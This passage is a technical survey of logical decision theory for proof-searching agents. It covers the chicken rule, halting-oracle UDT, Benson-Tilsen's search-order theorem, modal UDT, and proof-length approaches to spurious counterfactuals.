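Like Benson-Tilsen's agent, the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has a halting oracle. The oracle determines whether a given program will eventually stop, and the agent uses it to learn what a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove. A program that goes through all the proofs in S and stops when it finds one for a certain sentence will halt exactly when S proves that sentence. The agent therefore needs only one query to find out whether S proves the sentence, and the search needs no limit on proof length.

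One reader objected that a halting oracle can't answer questions about programs that consult the oracle, as this agent does. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only about searches for proofs. Such a search is an ordinary program, even if the sentence to be proved describes the agent. S does need some information about the oracle, but Slepnev thought it was enough to include the fact that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

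As before, A is the agent's program and U the world's. The agent takes three steps:

1. It goes through its possible actions in turn. If S proves that A() ≠ a for some action a, it takes a immediately.
2. For each action a, it finds a utility u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such u, it gives up. (Slepnev wrote that it should "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".)
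3. It takes the action with the highest utility it found.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. In Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking one box and action 2 is taking both. The proof that the agent takes one box uses two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". Both follow from the world's code, regardless of how A works.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S also proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". U can't return two different numbers, so S would prove that A() ≠ 1. In step 1 the agent would then take an action that S had proved it would not take, so S would have proved something false, which contradicts its soundness.

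So if S is sound, the rule never fires. Step 2 finds exactly one utility for each action, and step 3 selects one box. A program that always returned 1 would do just as well in this problem, but Slepnev's agent also works in many others. For example, it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, because S proves that both players make the same choice.

Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make S inconsistent, but readers pointed out that it would only make S unsound. Inconsistency requires S to prove both that A() ≠ 1 and that A() = 1. If the agent inspects action 1 first, a proof of A() ≠ 1 does lead to a proof of A() = 1, because S can verify the first proof and derive from the code that the agent responds by taking action 1. Consistency is therefore enough to rule out a spurious proof about the action that the agent inspects first. To derive the same contradiction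 for the next action, S would also have to prove that the rule did not fire on the earlier one, which it can't do if it is consistent.

In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) wrote out the proofs for a similar agent with two actions. The proofs assume only that Peano arithmetic remains consistent when its own consistency is added as an axiom. This assumption is weaker than soundness, and anyone who thinks the axioms of arithmetic are true should accept it.

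### What the rule hides from the agent

The argument in Lemma 2 applies to any action. If S is sound, it can't prove that the agent won't take a particular action. It also can't prove which action the agent will take, because that would rule out the others. Adding "A() = a" to S as an axiom therefore creates no contradiction, whichever action a is. The theorems of this larger system describe what follows from taking a. Every action thus has a consistent set of consequences, even though the program is deterministic and takes only one action.

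The chicken rule prevents only S from proving what the agent will choose. The two lemmas show that the agent takes one box, but they rely on the soundness of S, which S can't prove. The agent responds only to what S proves, so if S is Peano arithmetic, an observer can carry out the argument in standard set theory, which is stronger, without affecting the agent. This answers one reader's objection that any system that can formalize this argument must be unsound, because it would prove that A() ≠ 2 and the agent would respond by taking both boxes.

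*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) compares the rule to the standard proof that no program can solve the halting problem. If a program could predict whether any given program halts, another program could obtain the prediction about itself and do the opposite. The chicken rule uses the same trick on a predictor that does exist, the agent's own proof system. The agent would make any prediction about its choice false, so a sound system makes none. The system can still prove conditional statements such as "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", and a consequentialist agent needs only these to compare its options.

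A reader suggested a milder rule, under which the agent would skip step 1 and, in step 3, ignore any action that S proves it won't take. Nesov objected that this agent would be asking "What do the laws of nature say I'm going to do?" instead of what it should do. If the agent has a default action, which it takes if it has ruled out everything, it would take that action whatever the payoffs are. This follows from Löb's theorem. If S proved that the agent takes the default, the agent would rule out every other action and take the default. S can prove this implication from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent takes the default, and the agent does so.

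### Benson-Tilsen's theorem

Benson-Tilsen investigated whether a suitable search order could protect a proof-searching agent without the chicken rule. In this model, the agent has a finite list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The payoff uᵢ of each action aᵢ depends only on what the agent does, and its value is provable in arithmetic. As in the 5-and-10 problem, the agent records the first utility that the oracle confirms for each action, then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. It breaks ties in favor of the action later in the list.

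Let fᵢ be the first utility the agent tries in its search for aᵢ. The agent always records either fᵢ or the true payoff uᵢ. Suppose it records some other value v. Then arithmetic proves both "if the agent takes aᵢ, its utility is v" and the same conditional with uᵢ, so it proves that the agent doesn't take aᵢ. But then it proves every conditional that starts with "if the agent takes aᵢ", including the one with fᵢ, and the agent would have stopped there. The order in which the agent tries the other utilities therefore makes no difference.

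An action aₖ *dominates* aᵢ if uₖ and fₖ are both greater than fᵢ. (If two values are equal, the later action's value counts as greater.) The agent can't take a dominated action. Suppose arithmetic proved that the agent does not take aᵢ. The agent would then record fᵢ for aᵢ and either uₖ or fₖ for aₖ. Both are greater than fᵢ, so it would not take aᵢ. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take aᵢ.

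An action is *safe* if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, there is always exactly one safe action, and the agent takes it. There can't be two, because a safe action dominates every action that pays more, which makes those actions unsafe. Any action that pays less is also unsafe, because it doesn't dominate the safe action.

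The theorem gives these results for the choice between a $5 note and a $10 note:

| First utility searched for the $5 note | First utility searched for the $10 note | Does the $5 note dominate? | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes, because its true payoff and its first searched utility are both 5, which is greater than 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 10 | No, because its true payoff of 5 is less than 10 | $10 |

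In the first case, the $5 note is safe because it dominates the only action that pays more. The $10 note is unsafe because a worse action dominates it. In the second case, the $5 note is unsafe because it does not dominate the better action, and the $10 note is safe.

The second result also follows from the agent's code. The oracle immediately confirms a utility of 10 for the $10 note. For the $5 note, the agent records 10 if arithmetic proves that it won't take the note, and 5 otherwise. If it records 5, it takes the $10. If it records 10, the notes tie, and it takes the $10 if that note comes later in the list. If the $5 note comes later, a tie would lead the agent to take the $5 after arithmetic had proved that it wouldn't. This is impossible if arithmetic is sound, so the agent records 5 and takes the $10.

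### The only search order that always works

Benson-Tilsen concludes as a corollary that if a designer knows which actions and utilities are possible but not which action yields which utility, the only search order that guarantees the best result starts with the highest possible utility for every action. If no utility is highest, the search starts with ∞, a symbol that counts as greater than any number.

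This order works because an action can dominate another only if its true payoff is greater than the value where the other's search starts. Nothing exceeds the highest possible utility, so no worse action can dominate the best one. Other orders can fail. Suppose the search starts at 7 for a₁ and at 20 for a₂, and that a₂ actually yields 8. Both 8 and 20 are greater than 7, so a₂ dominates a₁, and the agent chooses a₂ even if a₁ would yield 1,000.

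Starting with ∞ has the same effect as the chicken rule. If arithmetic proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would record ∞ for it. The agent would then have to take an action recorded as ∞, which arithmetic had proved it would not take. If arithmetic is sound, this never happens. Benson-Tilsen calls playing chicken "the only way to win" because the agent then records only true payoffs.

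But starting with the highest possible utility doesn't always block self-knowledge. Suppose that 10 is the highest possible utility and the $10 note comes later in the list. Arithmetic can then prove from the agent's code that the agent takes the $10, because no recorded value can beat it. This makes "if I take the $5, I get 10" provable, and the agent records that spurious value. The spurious value does no harm, because the agent breaks the tie in favour of the $10 note. An agent can thus get the best result even when it can prove what it will do. The corollary requires searches to start high enough, but this blocks self-knowledge completely only when they start with ∞.

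Ties also create a small exception to the corollary. If there are two actions and each can yield only 0 or 10, an agent that starts at 10 for the earlier action and 0 for the later one will still always do best. The general argument requires a possible payoff between the low starting value and the best payoff, and there isn't one here.

The corollary applies only to logically omniscient agents, which can find out everything that arithmetic proves, and to transparent worlds, where arithmetic settles the utility of each action. It also covers just one family of algorithms, which differ only in their search order. This family excludes Slepnev's earlier agent, which compares all the utilities it can prove within a length limit, and any agent that uses some other test to choose between provable conditionals. Benson-Tilsen claims only "some small evidence" that logically omniscient agents may have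 to cripple their own self-knowledge, and sees this as a reason to study agents that don't know all the consequences of their beliefs.

### Sabotage and self-modification

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. But the agent loses only statements about which action it will take, and keeps the conditional statements it uses to choose.

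The loss matters more if the agent can learn about its choice from outside. One of Slepnev's readers imagined an agent that watches an exact copy of itself act in an identical situation. If the agent added what it saw to its axioms, it could prove that it would do the same, and the chicken rule would make it do something else. An updateless agent can avoid this by treating the sight of the copy as an input rather than an axiom and choosing how to respond to it, as it does with Omega's request for $100.

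Benson-Tilsen also asks whether the agent would delete the rule from its code if it could. The rule never fires if arithmetic is sound, and deleting it might save effort. But even when the rule doesn't fire, its presence in the code prevents arithmetic from proving that the agent won't take some action. Without it, an agent with an unlucky search order would take the $5. The agent also can't prove that the rule never fires, since such a proof would establish that arithmetic is consistent. These points favour keeping the rule, but they don't prove that the agent would keep it, and Benson-Tilsen leaves the question open.

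### Doing without the oracle

The full chicken rule requires a halting oracle, which no real agent has. If an ordinary program halts, its choice can be proved in arithmetic by tracing the run step by step. This agent's choice can't be proved, so the agent isn't computable. Nisan first described an early form of it as computable but withdrew the claim after a reader questioned it.

In his slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev asks what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost". On that view, the oracle helps define a standard that real agents could try to approximate. He also notes that one can restate such agents in provability logic, where an ordinary program can work out the answer.

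Nesov proposed a version of the rule that an ordinary program can follow. The agent only has to remain ignorant of its choice until it has made it. Suppose the straightforward proofs of what each action yields are at most L long, and the agent searches proofs in order of length. Before comparing actions, it looks through all proofs up to a length slightly greater than 2L. If it finds a proof of what it will do, it does something else.

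The chicken rule prevents the agent from finding spurious proofs before it chooses. In Newcomb's problem, suppose there were a proof of "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" no longer than L. Combining it with the straightforward proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 would give a proof that A() ≠ 1, only slightly longer than 2L. The agent would have found that proof in its first search and taken one box, which would make the proof's conclusion false. If the system is sound, the spurious proof therefore can't exist, and the agent finds only the right values.

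The designer has to know L, so this version brings back a constant that depends on the problem. A reader pointed out that the length of the first search is part of the agent's code, and changing the code could make proofs about the agent longer. L might then increase along with the search that is supposed to cover it. Nesov agreed that this could happen, but it isn't a problem in his Newcomb example, where the straightforward proofs don't depend on the agent's internals. In other problems, the designer needs an upper limit for L that holds however long the first search is.

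### Games between different agents

The three-step agent gives up if S can't prove a utility for each of its actions. Slepnev hoped it would succeed in the problems people informally call fair, where the payoff depends only on what the agent does, but he had no strong argument that it succeeds in exactly those problems. A reader suggested assigning a utility of zero to actions with no provable payoff. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would run but was reluctant to call it optimal. Actions without provable payoffs often occur in games between players who are not identical. He considered games between different programs moderately difficult, and wrote that "we have no foothold at all" in games with different payoffs for each player.

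Even a tiny difference between the players can cause trouble. Suppose two three-step agents, A and B, play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both agents use Peano arithmetic, and their programs differ only in step 1, where A inspects defection first and B inspects cooperation first.

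Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to it doesn't create a contradiction. Call the resulting system T. An inconsistent system proves everything, so according to T the chicken rule fires for each agent on the first action it inspects. T therefore proves that A defects and gets 5, and that B cooperates and gets 0. Since T is consistent and proves everything that arithmetic proves, the only utility that arithmetic could prove for A's defection is 5, and the only one it could prove for B's cooperation is 0.

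Suppose arithmetic did prove "if A defects, A gets 5". If A also found a utility for cooperating, it would defect, because cooperating never gives it more than 3. The proven sentence would then require B to cooperate. But B won't cooperate for a utility of 0 when defecting gives it at least 1. So A must give up in step 2, because it lacks a provable utility for at least one of the two actions.

Two agents that would cooperate with their exact copies thus fail to cooperate with each other because of a check that is never triggered. Here, the problem would disappear if both programmers used the same order. But the example shows that an agent's success against a copy is little evidence of how it will do against other agents.

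### When the rule itself distorts the comparison

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, and any other action yields 5. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so an agent should take action 1. But a three-step agent that has two actions, reasons in Peano arithmetic, and inspects action 1 first will take the other action and get 5.

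Let C be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, arithmetic is inconsistent", and suppose that arithmetic proves C. Then it proves that action 1 pays 0, while the world's code shows that action 2 pays 5. Unless the chicken rule fires, these are the only utilities step 2 can find, so the agent takes action 2. It would take action 1 only if the rule fired on that action. As shown earlier, a proof that the agent won't take the action it inspects first would make arithmetic inconsistent. So if C is provable, C is true. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem arithmetic proves C. The agent therefore finds a utility of 0 for action 1 and takes action 2.

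The chicken rule works as intended in this example, because arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't take action 1. But arithmetic can prove that the agent would take action 1 only if the rule were triggered, and that the action would then yield nothing. The agent therefore judges the action by what would happen if its own proof system were inconsistent.

One can reply that this world isn't transparent, because the payoff of action 1 depends on a fact that can't be proved or disproved in arithmetic. An agent using a stronger system that can prove arithmetic is consistent would take the 10. But someone could write a similar world in which the payoff depended on the stronger system's consistency instead.

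*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* calls the rule "a hack" because it prevents one contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals. That criticism fits the consistency example, but the post's own examples are less convincing. In one of them, an agent always pictures the number of the note it is about to take. Someone with its brain scans proves that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will take the $5. If it took the $10, it would picture a 10 instead, which is a contradiction, so any utility for taking the $10 becomes provable. The post concludes that the chicken rule can't help, because the agent has only proved something about its mental image. But a system that proves these facts also proves that the agent won't take the $10, and an agent with an oracle would detect this in step 1. The example threatens only an agent with a limited search,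 which might find the spurious utility before it found the proof that it won't take the $10.

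## Logical repairs without an explicit chicken rule

The chicken rule changes how the agent reacts to a proof about itself. In 2012, Nesov tried changing the proof system instead. A hostile source of valid proofs can steer an agent into any action, so whatever supplies the proofs can override the agent's preferences. Nesov proposed building the preferences into the proof system, which makes it a consequentialist formal system, and having the agent follow its theorems.

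### Consequentialist formal systems

In Nesov's scheme, a sentence S becomes a theorem if proving it would lead to the best possible utility. For every sentence S and every number u, the system has the axiom

[(□S → U = u) and U ≤ u] → S,

where □ means "provable in this system". Nesov called these moral axioms. To use them, a designer adds a new symbol B with no meaning of its own. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a proof of B, and action 2 if it finds a proof of not-B. Suppose action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 5. A proof of B would then lead to a utility of 10, and no utility is higher, so the moral axiom makes B a theorem. The agent finds the proof and takes action 1.

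Earlier agents compared sentences of the form "if A = a, then U = u", which all become provable once the agent can refute A = a. Nesov's system instead uses sentences of the form "if A = a is provable, then U = u". Refuting A = a is not enough to make these vacuous, because the system would have to prove that "A = a" is unprovable. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving even one sentence unprovable would also prove the system consistent, and a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This prevents spurious counterfactuals from arising in the usual way, while still allowing the agent to prove which action it will take.

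One reader worried that Löb's theorem would make every action provable, because the agent does whatever the system proves. But the agent responds to proofs about B and not to proofs about its own action, so the theorem doesn't apply. Nesov thought that a system like this might be able to prove what its agents would do, if someone could repair the axioms. They needed repair because another reader had shown that they prove everything. Take a world where U is either 5 or 10, and let C be the sentence "0 = 1":

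1. The moral axiom for C and 10 is [(□C → U = 10) and U ≤ 10] → C. Since U ≤ 10 is a theorem, this shortens to (□C → U = 10) → C.
2. If C were unprovable, "□C → U = 10" would be true because its "if" part would be false, and C would follow. But C is false. The system therefore proves □C.
3. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the system also proves □S for every sentence S.
4. Given □S, the moral axiom for S and u shortens to U = u → S.
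5. U is either 5 or 10, and S follows in both cases. The system therefore proves S, whatever S is.

The trouble is that each moral axiom also implies its contrapositive, which says that if S is false, then S is provable and the utility is below its maximum. One reader suggested replacing the axiom with a rule of inference that lets the system add S only after proving the part in brackets. The reader wasn't at all confident that this would work, and it fails for the agent above if the agent looks for a proof of B before a proof of not-B. An inconsistent system would prove B, and the agent would take action 1 and get 10. The system can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then U = 10", so the new rule adds 0 = 1.

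Another suggestion was to allow moral axioms only for empty symbols such as B. This blocks the derivations that start from "0 = 1", but Nesov had already noticed another problem. Once the system has proved B, it can prove that U = 10, which satisfies the conditions of every other moral axiom for 10. If not-B has such an axiom, then not-B becomes a theorem too. The game with two numbered copies, which win only if their answers differ, causes a similar problem because it has two winning policies. The sentences that would bring them about contradict each other, yet each qualifies equally as a theorem. Nesov was unsure how much of his proposal, which would have allowed unlimited self-knowledge, could be salvaged.

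### Modal UDT

Slepnev kept the axioms of arithmetic and changed the search. He described the new agent, now called modal UDT, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), posted under the name cousin_it. The name comes from provability logic, the modal logic in which the agent is written. Its sentences consist of propositional letters, the usual connectives and □, which here means "provable in Peano arithmetic".

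Provability logic is useful here because it makes self-reference manageable. A sentence can be defined in terms of itself as long as every mention of it falls inside a □. The definition then has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and an ordinary program can determine whether that solution is true. The restriction suits an agent that is part of its world. The world can run the agent to compute its action, but an agent that ran the world would have to run itself again, and so on forever, so it can only prove things about the world.

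In the smallest example, the agent is a single sentence A, which is true if the agent acts and false if it refrains. Let O be the outcome it wants. The definition

A ↔ □(A → O)

has the agent act exactly when arithmetic proves that acting implies O. Suppose first that O is A itself. Then "A → O" is trivially provable, so the agent acts and gets what it wants. Now suppose that O is not-A, so that the agent gets what it wants by refraining. The definition reduces to A ↔ □(not-A), and its solution is the sentence "arithmetic is inconsistent". That sentence is false, so the agent refrains and again gets what it wants. But arithmetic can't prove that the agent refrains, because that would prove its own consistency. The agent's choice is thus provable in the first case and unprovable in the second, even though neither agent has a chicken rule.

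With more actions and outcomes, the algorithm is:

1. Start with the best outcome. Go through the actions in a fixed order, and take the first action a for which arithmetic proves "if I take a, I get this outcome".
2. If there is no such action, do the same for the next-best outcome, and continue down to the worst.
3. If no action provably leads to any outcome, take a default action.

Slepnev's own version collects every provable pair of action and outcome and then picks the pair with the best outcome, which gives the same result.

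When choosing between $5 and $10, an agent that checks the $10 note first immediately finds a proof that taking it yields $10, and takes it. If the agent checks the $5 note first, it looks for an arithmetic proof that "if I take the $5, I get $10". Arithmetic could prove this only by proving that the agent doesn't take the $5. But the agent would respond to such a proof by taking the $5, so if arithmetic is sound, no such proof exists. The agent then checks the $10 note and takes it.

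The search order serves the same purpose as the chicken rule, as it does for Benson-Tilsen's agent when every search starts with the highest possible utility. If arithmetic proved that the agent won't take a certain action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the search would end in its first round. The agent would then take either that action, which is impossible if arithmetic is sound, or another one that provably leads to the best outcome.

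Slepnev at first claimed that his agent can't prove any spurious counterfactuals. Fallenstein pointed out a harmless exception, which also applies to Benson-Tilsen's search order. If the agent checks the $10 note first, it provably takes that note, so the spurious counterfactual "if I take the $5, I get $10" is also provable in arithmetic. Slepnev accepted the corrected claim that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. Modal UDT therefore restricts self-knowledge less than the explicit rule does, but the agent still can't rule out an action unless it gets the best outcome.

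### How well modal UDT can do

Fallenstein formalized the idea of a fair problem in provability logic. A problem is *provably extensional* if the logic proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

No decision theory of this kind does best on every such problem. For any theory T, one can write an "evil" problem that computes what T does on that same problem, then gives the second-best outcome to any agent that makes the same choice and the best outcome to any agent that chooses differently. T therefore does worse than a trivial agent that always takes some other action. The problem is provably extensional because the outcome depends only on the agent's action. One reader objected to an informal version of this argument, saying that the rival wins only because it gets to think for longer. A UDT agent that was told the rival's decision could do equally well.

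Fallenstein then proved a weaker optimality result. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom that can be added to arithmetic so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the larger system, gets the best outcome any agent could get. In the first proof, the axiom states what each action yields. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, and because the larger system proves only true statements, the search can't end earlier on a false one. This is modest evidence for modal UDT, since the axiom gives the agent the whole payoff table.

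*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens the theorem by showing that modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory on a provably extensional problem if its proof system can prove which action the rival takes and which outcome the rival gets. The agent can then prove that taking the same action would give it the same outcome, so its search stops at that outcome or one at least as good. The axioms no longer have to be tailored to the problem. A strong enough statement of consistency suffices, such as "arithmetic is consistent", or the stronger "arithmetic remains consistent when its own consistency is added as an axiom", and so on up the scale. A statement far enough up this scale settles any given sentence of provability logic without free letters. The same result holds for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule. However, no single statement of consistency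 suffices for every problem, because modal UDT with any given proof system has its own evil problem.

These theorems fail if the payoff depends on what arithmetic can prove about the agent's action. Consider two worlds in which an agent can press a button or not. In the first, it gets a prize exactly when arithmetic proves that it presses. In the second, it gets a prize exactly when arithmetic proves that it doesn't. An agent that always presses wins in the first world, and one that never presses wins in the second, but no modal decision theory wins in both. Such a theory chooses based only on which statements are provable. If arithmetic were inconsistent, every statement would be provable, and the agent would do the same thing in both worlds. Arithmetic can prove this. So if it could also prove that the agent presses in the first world and doesn't press in the second, it would prove its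 own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. At least one of the two proofs therefore doesn't exist, and the agent gets no prize in that world.

Limits on what arithmetic can prove about the agent protect it from spurious counterfactuals, but here they also cost the agent money. To win in both worlds, the agent would have to respond to the difference between them in a way that a predictor using the same arithmetic could foresee.

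### A problem that modal UDT gets wrong

Fallenstein also found a problem where the implicit chicken rule distorts the comparison of actions. Action 2 always yields the middle outcome, say $5. Action 1 yields $10 unless arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case action 1 yields nothing. If arithmetic is sound, it never proves that an agent won't take an action that the agent does take. An agent that simply takes action 1 therefore gets $10, but modal UDT takes action 2 and gets $5.

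Let A₁ be the sentence "the agent takes action 1". Arithmetic proves the strange conditional A₁ → □(not-A₁), which means that the agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that it doesn't. The proof uses Löb's theorem, so we may assume that this conditional is provable and have to derive that it is true:

1. If the conditional is provable, then so is "if I take action 1, I get nothing", because that is how the world treats an agent that provably doesn't take action 1.
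2. Suppose the agent does take action 1. It can always prove that action 2 yields $5, so its search would have stopped there unless it had already found a proof that action 1 yields $10 or $5.
3. Either of those sentences, combined with "if I take action 1, I get nothing", refutes A₁. So arithmetic proves not-A₁, as the conditional requires.

By Löb's theorem, the conditional is provable outright, and so is "if I take action 1, I get nothing". The agent can't find a proof that action 1 yields anything better, so it takes the $5.

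One can picture arithmetic as describing every world its axioms don't rule out, including strange ones where 0 = 1 is "provable". The agent judges an action by what happens in all the worlds where it takes that action. It takes action 1 only in strange worlds, where it has found a "proof" that it won't, and in those worlds the action yields nothing. The agent takes action 2 in the real world, so it doesn't count the $10 that action 1 would have yielded there.

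This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, because the payoff depends on what is provable about the agent and not only on what the agent does. A stronger proof system avoids this trap, but as in the earlier consistency example, someone can write a world that traps the stronger system in the same way.

The mistake is worrying because there is no sign that anything has gone wrong. In a world that rewards action 1 if arithmetic is consistent and action 2 if it isn't, modal UDT can't prove what either action yields, so it falls back on its default, and an observer can see that its choice isn't well founded. In Fallenstein's problem, however, arithmetic proves exactly one outcome for each action. Fallenstein had earlier shown that modal UDT chooses the best action in all such cases, if we accept the provable outcomes as the real consequences of the actions. By that standard, taking $5 is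 optimal.

### Judging counterfactuals by the length of their proofs

A logical repair could instead keep all the provable conditionals and sort the good ones from the bad. Philosophers face a similar task with counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is impossible. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so presumably could not have been fish. On the orthodox account, "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be the same" are both true, though they seem to conflict. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that standard accounts of counterfactuals can't describe an idealised decision procedure.

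At a workshop on decision theory, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if φ → ψ has a much shorter proof than φ → not-ψ, then ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ. Participants nicknamed this "the Trolljecture" because it seemed bound to be false but they struggled to find a counterexample. Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter", "genuine" and the choice of proof system undefined. If he had fixed the proof system, for example, someone could have refuted the conjecture with a fact that has a short proof only in another system.

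The test works well in simple cases. In the 5-and-10 problem, "if I take the $10, I get $10" follows in a line or two from the world's code, while the spurious "if I take the $10, I get nothing" needs a longer proof that goes through the agent's own reasoning. The test also doesn't limit the agent's self-knowledge. An agent may prove that it won't take the $10 and still judge correctly what would have happened if it had, provided that the proof about itself is longer than the proof about the outcome. Slepnev objected to a related test because proof lengths depend on details of the formal system, but this doesn't show that the conjecture is false for natural systems.

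*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* does. It uses the world that misled the three-step agent, where action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 yields 5. A simpler agent now takes action 1 if arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Arithmetic again proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", this time as follows:

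1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then arithmetic must be consistent, because of how the world pays.
2. The agent took action 1, so it found a proof that action 1 yields 10. Arithmetic can check this search, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that the agent gets 10.
3. Since arithmetic is consistent, it can't also prove that action 1 yields 0. So one can add the supposition in step 1 to arithmetic without creating a contradiction.
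4. All of this follows from arithmetic and the supposition. Together they therefore prove their own consistency, which is possible only if they are inconsistent. Arithmetic thus refutes the supposition.

Arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 0, but it doesn't prove that action 1 yields something other than 0, because it can't rule out its own inconsistency and that the agent takes action 1 for that reason. According to the conjecture, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. But the agent's choice surely doesn't affect whether arithmetic is consistent.

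The difference in proof length between two provable conditionals can also be made arbitrarily large. Suppose the agent searches only through proofs of up to n symbols and takes action 2. Arithmetic can then prove "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10" by simulating the agent and showing that it doesn't take action 1. This proof must be longer than n symbols, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the misleading proof grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n.

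Even if counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows, that doesn't justify the conjecture's definite and wrong answer about what action 1 would yield. People know that arithmetic is consistent, but someone who reasons only within arithmetic doesn't, and so should have no opinion about what the action would yield. A more convincing explanation, given with the counterexample, is that the proof reasons from an effect to its cause. It infers from the agent's action that the agent's search must have succeeded, but the search causes the action. This is "causally backwards" when the question is what an act would bring about. CDT avoids the problem by cutting the link between an act and its causes, but nobody had a good equivalent for logic. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* makes a similar complaint, that one can't judge a choice good merely because it was the right one in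 the circumstances where one imagines making it.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture by adding what people know to the premises. It gives each possible consequence a score between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the shortest proof of the consequence is much shorter than that of its negation. For the counterexample, the premises are that arithmetic is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These premises contradict the facts about the agent, but the score still gives an answer. A utility of 10 follows from the premises and the world's code in a few lines. Deriving a utility of 0 takes longer, because the proof has to use Gödel's theorem that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The score therefore favours 10, which is the correct answer.

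The score is most informative when the contradiction in the premises takes a long time to find. It can support fairly confident conclusions about mathematics in a world where Fermat's Last Theorem is false, because the theorem's proof is so long, but not in a world where 0 = 1. The revised test describes only how an observer should judge an agent's options, and does not cover an agent that uses the score to choose. According to an update at the top of the post, this version has a counterexample too.

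*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. The variant gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but it requires a generalised notion of probability. A well-defined answer can still be wrong, as the one from Garrabrant's test was in the counterexample.

### Threatening to do the impossible

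*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) presents what its author first took to be a new solution. The agent is a program f with a finite set of options, and the utility u is another program, which may refer to f. For each option s, arithmetic must prove "if f = s, then u = r" for some number r. The agent looks for these proofs and picks the option with the highest r. But if it finds a proof that f ≠ s for some option s, it immediately returns s.

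This clause resembles a device Barkley Rosser used to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a sentence asserting that if it has a proof, its negation has a shorter one. If arithmetic is consistent, the clause never takes effect. The post claims that if the shortest proof assigning a utility to option s has length n, then no proof of f ≠ s has length n or less. The agent would have found such a proof and returned s, which would make arithmetic inconsistent. The agent therefore can't reach a spurious counterfactual by first refuting f = s and then deriving anything from it. The post favors this over the common remedy of having the agent take each option with some small probability, because it allows the bad option to remain logically impossible.

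The guarantee excludes only short refutations of f = s. A spurious conditional can still have a proof that doesn't begin with such a refutation, as the proofs based on Löb's theorem show. The post suggests searching a little further, for example to n + 100, but Nesov's bounded chicken rule has to search to slightly more than twice the length of the ordinary proofs to exclude these spurious ones.

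Nesov replied that the idea already existed as the chicken rule, and the author acknowledged this in a note at the top of the post. Nesov also pointed out that the version in provability logic doesn't need the rule, and that a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes a halting oracle unnecessary. The author welcomed this, having thought it "a bit 'cheating'" to give a program an oracle that its own formal system couldn't decide.

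The post includes a tongue-in-cheek version for people. Someone walking past a lake considers jumping in. If she ever concludes unconditionally that she won't, she has to jump. She therefore can't dismiss the option as something she would never do, and has to think about what the swim would be like. She may still conclude that she won't jump if she chooses to walk on, because that conclusion is conditional.

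The agent's ignorance in this scheme is temporary. Once it has chosen, anyone can run the program again and prove what it returns, and every conditional about the options it rejected is then vacuously true. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* objects to material conditionals in general on this ground. A later version of the agent, or an observer with more computing power, may be able to prove what the agent chooses when the agent itself cannot. Two agents can then disagree about whether a third agent's action was good just because they can prove different things about it.

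## Probabilities for one's own actions

The agents in the last three sections judge their options by what they can prove. An agent that uses probabilities, as Dai's original one did, can be confident about its own choice without having a proof, but Benson-Tilsen points out that spurious counterfactuals still arise in a different form. To find the expected utility of an act a, the agent has to divide by P(a), which is zero if it is certain that it won't do a. The expected utility of a is then undefined, whereas a proof-searching agent that can prove it won't do a can also prove that a has any utility whatsoever.

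An agent can reach this position just by knowing enough about its own probabilities. It may then be able to calculate the expected utilities of some acts and deduce from these that it won't choose those acts. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent certain that it will take the $5 has no expected utility for taking the $10 to compare with that of taking the $5.

### Acts that the agent almost never performs

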